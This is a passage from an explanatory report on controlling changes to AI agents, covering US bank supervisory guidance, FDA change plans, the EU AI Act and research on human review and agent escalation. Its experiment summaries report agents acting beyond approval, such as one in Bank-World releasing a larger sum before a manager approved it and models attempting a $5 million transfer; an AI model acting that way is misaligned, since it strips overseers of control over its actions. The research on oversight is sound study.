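The last two changes are easy to overlook because they don't alter the software. If reviewers handle 1,350 cases a month and the extra pressure raises their error rate from 2% to 5%, they make about 68 mistakes a month instead of 27, while every figure on the agent's dashboard stays the same. A smaller audit doesn't cause mistakes, but it can miss them, so the monthly report may still show no errors when the agent has become much worse.

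The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) likewise warns that giving an agent new authority or access to customer data may materially alter its risk, even if the underlying model is unchanged.

### What US bank supervisors advise

US banks have had detailed guidance on managing models since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on complex models with too little independent challenge.

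SR 11-7 gave detailed guidance on validators' reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge a model's developers, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgment.

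Under SR 26-2, the scrutiny a model needs depends largely on its *materiality*, which combines its exposure (how much its output matters to the bank's decisions) with the importance of its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Watching for these conditions helps guard against scope creep. For example, a model that sorts complaint letters may be immaterial until somebody uses its ranking to decide which accounts to freeze.

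When a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, the agencies advise it to consider analysing the new use further and to check whether its existing controls can manage the added risk. They also warn that an accurate, well-built model can still be high-risk if people misapply it.

A bank that buys a model may never see its code or data. The agencies still advise the bank to have the model validated, by its own staff or an outside party, and to keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes. This monitoring detects a vendor's unannounced change only after the changed model has started to influence decisions, so the bank also needs advance notice of changes from the vendor and acceptance tests before the changed model goes into use.

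SR 26-2 keeps the older idea of *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. But it puts less weight on reporting lines and more on the rigour of the review. Small banks, which may not have a separate review team, may welcome this. However, a validator who reports to the manager asking for the change may find it hard to stay rigorous.

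The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion before, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. The guidance is not binding. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but the agencies may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the American Banker piece, the label "guidance" probably settles little, since SR 11-7 was also called guidance and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that it was a rule.

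### The gap for generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI. The agencies excluded these models because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose controls for them through their ordinary risk management. The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank ran the refund agent, both the language model and the $200 limit would probably fall outside the guidance.

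The American Banker piece accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It says the gap is most serious where several agents work together, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. A second American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must deal with the risks anyway.

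Citing unnamed sources, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that US bank examiners were asking about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches", and that a central concern was whether AI systems stay within their authorised limits. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), all three agencies were asking how banks approve and monitor the actions of agents. Banks had to answer without knowing what the agencies would consider a good answer.

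The agencies' reason is a sound argument against detailed rules, such as a fixed interval between tests, because such rules could be out of date within a year. It is a weaker argument against general principles, such as recording the approved use, analysing any extension of that use and letting someone independent challenge a change, because these are sensible for any technology.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that the three agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future", with questions about how banks use generative AI and agents. The request was still only planned in June, and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns examinations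 of banks' IT.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, closed part of the gap on 4 November 2026. It takes its title from the US government's new term for AI. The framework mainly addresses generative and agentic systems, but it also covers simple ones. The OCC notes that a rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

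According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document an agent's purpose, the actions it may take and the data it may use, and may reassess its risk. It may do this before deployment and again after a material change. The framework suggests these steps but creates no new requirements. Only the OCC has issued it, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have not joined.

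Vendors may modify a model or add an agent to a product while the bank's contract stays the same, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains. The OCC would have banks consider whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence*. These expectations may still change. The agencies have proposed less prescriptive guidance on outside suppliers, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), and in November they gave the public more time to comment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

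### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices can have some changes approved in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device, which could mean a new submission every time software is retrained on new data. A maker can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without another submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

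A plan has three parts. For software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, they might contain the following:

- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes, such as retraining the software to read images from two more types of camera.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the update. It includes the pass mark, for example that the new version must detect at least as many cases as the old one on every camera.
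- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use this plan to turn the software into a test for glaucoma.

An official who approves a range of changes in advance can't examine the changed product and its test results, as she could with a single change, so she has to judge whether the test would expose a bad change. Advance approval commits the maker to a pass mark before it knows the results, so it can't lower the mark to avoid discarding months of work. But no outsider reviews the change when it is made, and by then the patients or the cameras may be different.

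Approving ranges for two or more settings also means approving every combination of values within them. If the retailer approves in advance any threshold from 0.94 to 0.96 and any automatic refund limit from $180 to $220, staff can choose 0.94 and $220 together without asking again. The approver must therefore be willing to accept an expected loss of up to $13.20 (6% of $220) on one automated request.

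### When a change triggers a new assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

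Like the FDA's approach, this rewards planning, but it involves less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, while providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system and lowers the score needed for a loan from 620 to 600, without changing the system's purpose. If the provider's assessment covered cut-offs from 580 to 650, the bank has not made a substantial modification. If the assessment covered only 620, the modification is substantial if it affects compliance, for example with the requirement for appropriate accuracy, and lawyers could disagree about whether it does.

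The answer matters to the bank because, under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. The same applies to an organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or that changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The retailer did the latter when it let its refund agent decide who may pay in instalments.

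The original supplier is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A retailer that overlooks such a clause could have to document a model whose supplier has no duty under Article 25 to hand over the documentation.

Article 3(23) covers only changes to the AI system. If the bank cuts its loan reviewers from five to four, the cut does not itself trigger a new assessment, though the bank must still assign competent people to oversee the system. The bank's own change control should therefore cover more than the Act's definition does.

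### A change record for the refund threshold

Suppose the retailer's reviewers can handle 1,500 cases a month and expect 1,450 in December instead of the usual 1,350. The average time to a decision would rise from about five hours to about 14, according to the simple queueing model used earlier. A shift manager asks to lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.94 for all refunds of up to $200. The approver agrees to a narrower change, recorded below, again with illustrative figures.

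| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Threshold from 0.95 to 0.94 for granting refunds of up to $150. Refusals and larger refunds stay at 0.95. |
| Requester | Shift manager, customer service, 9 November 2026. |
| Reason | 1,450 cases expected in December, against a capacity of 1,500. |
| Evidence | Two reviewers decided 400 past requests of this kind, scored between 0.94 and 0.95, without seeing the agent's answers. The agent was right on 378 (94.5%, plus or minus 2.2 points). |
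| Expected effect | The agent decides about 200 more requests a month alone. |
| Expected extra errors | About 7 a month: 11 by the agent instead of 4 by reviewers. |
| Expected cost per month | $420 more in wrong refunds, at $60 each; $1,200 less for reviews; $600 more for audits. |
| Distance from approved baseline | 0.01 below 0.95. The tolerated error rate rises from 5% to 6%, or by a fifth. The cumulative limit is a tenth, so the change needs a full review. |
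| Other temporary changes in force | None. |
| Approver | Head of payment risk, who works in finance and does not report to customer service. |
| Start and expiry | 23 November 2026 to 15 January 2027. The software then restores 0.95. |
| Rollback trigger | 11 or more errors in a monthly random audit of 100 of these requests, or any change to the model or prompt. |
| Rollback | Any reviewer on shift may restore 0.95 at once. Staff tested this on 20 November. |

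The approver used the cost rule to set the $150 limit. If the agent is right 94% of the time, automating a decision costs 6% of the refund on average, while a review costs $6 plus 2% of the refund. The two are equal at $150, and review costs less above that, so the manager's original request would have lost money on larger refunds. The approver left out refusals because the customer bears the cost of a wrong one.

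The cost line shows that the change saves the retailer only $780 a month before the audit and $180 after it. The main benefit is a shorter queue. Reviewers lose 200 cases and gain 100 audits, which brings them back to 1,350 cases and an average of about five hours. Knowing this, the approver can compare the change with other remedies, such as a temporary reviewer, which she could not have done if the manager had written "efficiency" as the reason.

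The rollback trigger balances false alarms against missed problems. If the true error rate is 5.5%, an audit will find 11 or more errors in 100 by chance only about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 15%, the audit will reach the trigger about nine times in ten. It would usually miss a rise to 8%, but at that rate reviewing a $60 refund still costs more than leaving it to the agent. Review is cheaper only when the agent's error rate is above 12%.

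The expiry date matters because nobody has a strong reason to remove a convenient setting after the December rush. If the manager wants to keep 0.94 after 15 January, she needs a new record with new evidence. A second renewal should lead to a decision about the baseline.

The retailer should also record the threshold, prompt and model version that applied to each refund. Otherwise, an auditor who finds in March that a December refund was wrong can't tell whether the agent broke the rule or followed a temporary one. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* recommends that banks keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including approvals, overrides and system changes.

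### Emergency changes

SR 26-2 allows for an "urgent business need" to use a conventional model before validation is complete. The agencies advise a bank in this position to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The precautions are sensible, but a manager could call almost any backlog an urgent business need. It is safer to define an emergency as harm that is happening or about to happen. The retailer's rules might be these:

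- Anyone who may stop the agent may also tighten a limit or restore the last approved version without asking first.
- Nobody may use the emergency procedure to loosen a limit, add a tool or extend the scope.
- A new fix, such as a rewritten prompt, needs a second person who did not write it. They must run it on a fixed set of old cases, including ones the agent handled correctly.
- Whoever makes the change informs the owner immediately and completes the record within one working day.
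- The change lapses after three working days unless the usual approver confirms it. The agent then returns to the approved version or, if that version is unsafe, remains suspended.

Sometimes the approved version is no longer available. Suppose the supplier finds a security flaw and withdraws the retailer's pinned version overnight, leaving only a newer one that the retailer has not tested. People cannot take over all 7,000 requests a month, so the retailer could let the new version grant refunds of up to $20 on its own and hold everything else for reviewers, in order of urgency. Under the cost rule, automation is the better choice for a $20 refund as long as the agent is right more than 68% of the time. The retailer can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the new version at $20, but not the same uncertainty at $200. The written rules should include this exception beforehand, because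 it relaxes the testing requirement even though it lowers the refund limit.

### Extending the scope

A scope extension needs more than a change record, because evidence about the old use may not apply to the new one. The agent has made thousands of correct refunds, but the warranty claims that the support team wants it to handle depend on the age of the product, the terms of the guarantee and the cause of the fault, none of which affect a refund for a late parcel. A score of 0.95 may mean 95% accuracy for refunds but only 85% for warranty claims.

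The team should therefore write a new policy entry with its own permitted actions, risk tier, owner and threshold, and have someone check whether the new purpose changes the agent's legal class. The agent then drafts decisions on real claims, while people decide the same claims without seeing its drafts. If a mistake on a warranty claim costs $400, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.965. To show that the agent's error rate just above that threshold is below 3.5%, the retailer would need 86 cases from that range without an error. The approver should consider letting the agent decide alone only after that, and at first for a limited period.

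The approved purpose must also be specific enough to test. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) advises banks to specify which data, tools and accounts an agent may use and exactly when it must stop and ask. A purpose such as "handles customer requests" is too broad because it would cover warranty claims, loyalty points and complaints about staff. If the purpose is instead "decides refunds on orders delivered in the past 60 days", the payment system can reject everything else.

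Sometimes the retailer will discover an extension after it has begun, for example when the support team has already sent the agent 300 warranty claims. The OCC's framework, as Mayer Brown quotes it, treats activity outside the approved purpose as a possible control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". The support team will probably argue that nothing has gone wrong, but the OCC's approach is right because a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the decisions were correct. The retailer should stop the new use, have people check the 300 decisions, and treat the request like any other, because otherwise teams could get approval fastest by starting without it.

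### Does formal control slow down fixes?

Formal control can slow fixes, and delay costs money. Suppose a faulty instruction makes the agent refuse two valid refunds a day, at $60 each. If approving the correction takes five days, the delay costs $600. Suppose an untested correction also has a one in 20 chance of causing a $7,200 loss, like the faulty update that ran for a weekend. Even a test certain to prevent that loss is worth only $360, which justifies a two-day delay costing $240 but not a five-day one.

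The retailer can reduce the cost of waiting by first tightening the AI's limits so that reviewers decide the affected requests. If the faulty instruction affects eight requests a day, reviewing them costs about $58 a day, including the cost of reviewers' errors. Waiting five days then costs about $290, which is less than the test is worth. This works only if the retailer can tell which requests the fault affects and its reviewers have time for them.

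The history of SR 11-7 partly supports the objection. Orrick notes that, according to industry feedback and the OCC's own comments, people applied the guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year. A separate 2021 statement addressed flexibility for rapid updates to models that detect money laundering, where criminals keep changing their methods. The agencies withdrew that statement in April 2026 without replacing it. According to FedScoop, the FDIC now acknowledges in its request for information that institutions may need room to test and improve new technology before fully relying on it.

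Slow approval can also undermine control. If every change takes three weeks, staff will describe a new prompt as a "wording correction" or combine ten changes in one request, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a problem. The retailer should therefore measure how long approvals take and how often staff bypass them. For routine fixes, it can approve the type of change and its test in advance, as the medical device plans do. For example, a correction to the agent's summary of the returns policy could go live the same day if it passes a fixed set of cases and does not change the agent's tools or limits.

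## Experiments on whether people and models catch errors

An approval step is useful only if the reviewer notices when the agent's proposal is wrong, and a confidence threshold is useful only if the agent hands over the requests it can't handle. Researchers test both by planting errors or impossible tasks and counting how many the reviewer or agent misses. Many experiments on people used older AI systems that classified images or predicted risks, but more recent ones tested people working with language models and agents.

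### Errors that rarely occur

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this *low-prevalence effect* in trained radiologists and airport security staff, whose targets are very rare. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

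The same effect could weaken the retailer's approval step as its agent improves. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to refund proposals, reviewers checking 1,000 proposals would miss 35 of 500 errors when half the proposals were wrong, and three of 10 when 1% were wrong. Fewer errors would get through with the better agent, but the retailer would pay $6,000 for reviews that caught only seven, or about $860 each. That is worth paying to prevent a $2,000 mistake, but not a $200 one. The earlier cost calculation assumed that reviewers miss a fixed 40% of wrong proposals. A retailer that measured this rate with its old agent should measure it again with a more accurate one.

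The rates will differ for refund proposals, because reading one is not a visual search, but the cause may be the same. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer's attention could also wander after approving 80 correct proposals in a row.

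### Wrong suggestions

An AI proposal can also make errors harder to catch, because the reviewer comes to expect the answer it suggests. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

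*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine, but warns against applying the figures to clinical practice. The product was simulated, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases.

Later work confirms that experience helps, though by varying amounts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With only nine readers, much of the difference between the groups could be due to individual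 differences.

Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. On an easy identification task, the West Point group's odds of following wrong AI advice were about 61% lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work. A refund screen meant to catch wrong approvals therefore encourages them if approving takes one click but every rejection requires a written reason.

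### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

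The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI recognised 73% of fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

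Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI. In an early trial of a language model in 2024, half of 50 physicians could use the model while they diagnosed written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that their median score was 76%, against 74% for physicians without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

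In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) returned to the question with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, they found much the same pattern, in that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments had also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The findings agree with the 2024 figures, which is reassuring because the two collections hardly overlap.

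These experiments don't show that the retailer should remove its reviewers, because they measure average performance and the retailer uses reviewers mainly where a mistake is expensive. Also, in more than 95% of the older systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, whereas the retailer gives some cases to the agent and others to people. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but this finding is exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. In the middle band, however, a reviewer checks every proposal, so the review may make decisions worse if the agent is better than the reviewer at some type of claim.

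### People who supervise agents

An agent's mistake may be in one of 30 steps, or it may be a step the agent left out. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or defective in a way that caused no visible failure. The researchers recorded what participants clicked and where they looked. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

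Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of approving an AI agent's actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never".

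| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, and people approved nearly half of them. In the group with its own rules, 81% of the rules were "ask", so most decisions still went to the participants. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

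Some of the approvals were sensible. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but did no harm. Without that action, the group asked to approve every action would have blocked about 68%. The comparison is also flawed because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with its own rules. Still, a refund policy full of "ask a person" entries has the same weakness, since each entry only postpones the decision to a moment when the reviewer may be in a hurry.

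### Which remedies help

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but it does not eliminate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Switching therefore did slightly more harm than good. Deciding first also takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole assessment. For the retailer, it makes most sense on expensive claims and in audits.

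Studies disagree on how much explanations help. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the task. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations or displayed confidence scores, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the screen had no meaningful effect on accuracy. This makes it less likely that better approval requests alone will solve the problem. To help, an explanation should let the reviewer check something quickly, for example by showing the courier's form next to the claim about what the customer signed for.

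Researchers have struggled to help people catch rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Making people answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. More recent experiments are somewhat more encouraging. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although rarity still affected detection more than reward did. A study that tested false feedback alongside motivation found that false feedback also reduces the effect of rarity, but a company could not mislead its reviewers for long without losing their trust.

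Seeded errors, or wrong proposals planted on purpose, are more practical and can also be used to measure review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes tracking the share of them that staff override, as a sign of whether people really make the decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends the same test for banks, with software that blocks the planted action before it takes effect. It adds that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the policy states.

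Suppose the retailer plants 50 wrong proposals in a month and reviewers reject 30. The catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 points, and the test costs $300 in reviews. The planted errors must resemble real ones, such as a refusal based on a signature for a sealed box, because reviewers who catch crude errors, such as a missing order number, may still miss realistic ones. The retailer should also count how many correct proposals reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors.

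The evidence on workload is more limited. In the tumour experiment, time pressure made people's estimates less accurate, but the rate of harmful switches stayed at about 7%. In Yan's experiment, the groups with fewer requests did not examine them more strictly. Having fewer cases may give reviewers time to check, but they also need some other reason to use it.

### Do models stop or ask when they should?

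Research on whether models decline to answer began with questions that have no good answer, for instance because they contain a false premise or omit a necessary fact. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of such questions. Larger models did little better. Training for step-by-step reasoning, which improves results in mathematics, made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs within reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even when their answers gave no indication of this.

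An AI agent that fails to stop when it should can move money or delete a file. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask. For example, an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook should not cancel before checking that a suitable seat exists. A model scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

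The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Half of the tasks were traps, so these scores do not measure how often the models would fail in ordinary work. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the sound tasks but held back on only 59.1% of the traps. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the evidence. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should not have, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

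*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks after removing a tool that each task needed. Even the best model carried on with 23.5% of these impossible tasks.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) examined escalation with the same cost rule that the retailer uses, assuming a perfect reviewer. Eight models predicted outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The researchers told each model how accurate predictions of that kind were, and asked it whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. For two other models it was above 100%, so by this estimate they would escalate most cases even if they were certain to be right. If a retailer left escalation to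 the model, changing models could multiply its review queue or almost empty it.

When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost option in 64.7% of cases at first. This rose to 75.8% when the prompt stated that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and to 87.1% when the model also reasoned for longer. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, stating the cost made little difference without extra reasoning. After training on worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time when it had the accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without it. It had learned the arithmetic but still needed to be given its true accuracy. It is therefore safer for ordinary software to compare a calibrated score with the threshold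 than for the model to judge whether its confidence is high enough.

Models can also be trained to ask for help better. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gives coding agents tasks with gaps or contradictions that appear only as the work proceeds. Some agents noticed no gap and were confidently wrong, some said they were very uncertain but made the mistake anyway, and others asked too many vague questions. Training a mid-sized model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its results, including in fields it wasn't trained on.

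A written approval rule does not guarantee that an agent will wait. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test in a simulated bank, an agent had to obtain approval before releasing reserve funds. A manager approved $43,650, but the agent then found evidence for $51,800 and submitted a new request. It saw that the new request was still pending and transferred the larger sum 85 seconds later. The manager approved the request about three minutes after the transfer. The same model waited in another attempt, and two attempts are too few to show how often it acts without approval. A payment system that compared the sum with the recorded approval would have blocked the transfer.

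### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), examined 41 policy documents and argued that people cannot provide the oversight they require. People overlook algorithms' errors, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Green also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and then blame the person overseeing it. His example is a Black man whom the Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

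Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin judgment that allowed courts to use risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use a score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and in that case the judge's discretion does not remove the worry about its errors.

The main reply is that much of the evidence comes from people with no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all used experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine with it used online workers, who are paid by the task and gain from finishing quickly. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In Yan's experiment, untrained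 people who had to approve each action blocked more than half of the unrequested ones, all of which would otherwise have gone ahead.

Green would still allow human review, but wants agencies to show by experiment that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it, and to assume that they cannot until then. The dispute is therefore largely about who has to prove what, and the experiments support Green's position. Catch rates vary too much with the task, the reviewer and the screen for anyone to infer them from an organisation chart. Before the retailer moves a refund to a more lenient tier because a person approves it, it should plant errors and measure how many that person catches. Green also argues that careful review of an unjust use, such as a surveillance system that should not exist, would only make the system harder to oppose, and no such test can settle that argument.

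### What laboratory tasks leave out

These two experiments were too short to show whether getting used to an AI makes reviewers better or worse at catching its errors. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, and Dratsch's radiologists read 50 images. A refund reviewer at the retailer handles about 270 cases a month, and over time she gets to know the agent's habits. That may help her spot an odd proposal, or it may lead her to think she no longer needs to look.

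Catch rates measured in a laboratory can be higher or lower than those in a workplace. Participants with nothing at stake may check less carefully than an employee would. But they know they are being tested, and they see far more errors than most reviewers do, which should make errors easier to find, according to Wolfe's results. The retailer cannot estimate its own catch rate by applying a fixed correction to a laboratory one.

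Trials in real workplaces avoid some of these problems but often don't measure whether people catch errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' consultations. Physicians who had its help wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't, which the researchers take as evidence against copying. But physicians who accepted a correct assessment they would have reached anyway would leave the same notes, so the result shows little about whether they would have caught a wrong one.

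Managers are also largely missing from these experiments. A reviewer who rejects a correct proposal immediately delays a customer, and her supervisor may ask why, but if she approves a wrong one, the error may never be discovered. When the queue is long and her manager counts cases per hour, she has reason to approve whatever looks plausible, even if she did well in a quiet test room. The retailer can measure the effect of this pressure by planting the same kinds of errors in an ordinary week and in the December rush, and comparing how many its reviewers catch.

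## Tests of what changes when a vendor updates a model

The retailer can plant errors to measure how many of its agent's mistakes the reviewers catch, but the result holds only for the model version running at the time. If the supplier replaces that version, the retailer's threshold, audit results and catch rates all apply to a model it no longer uses.

### How behaviour changes under the same name

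A company's software usually reaches a vendor's model through an *API*, an interface that accepts requests addressed to a model by name. At least four things can change the answers that come back under that name:

- The name may be an *alias*, which the vendor can point at a newer model. On Google's cloud service, gemini-2.0-flash looks like a fixed version, but Google listed it as an alias that updates automatically.
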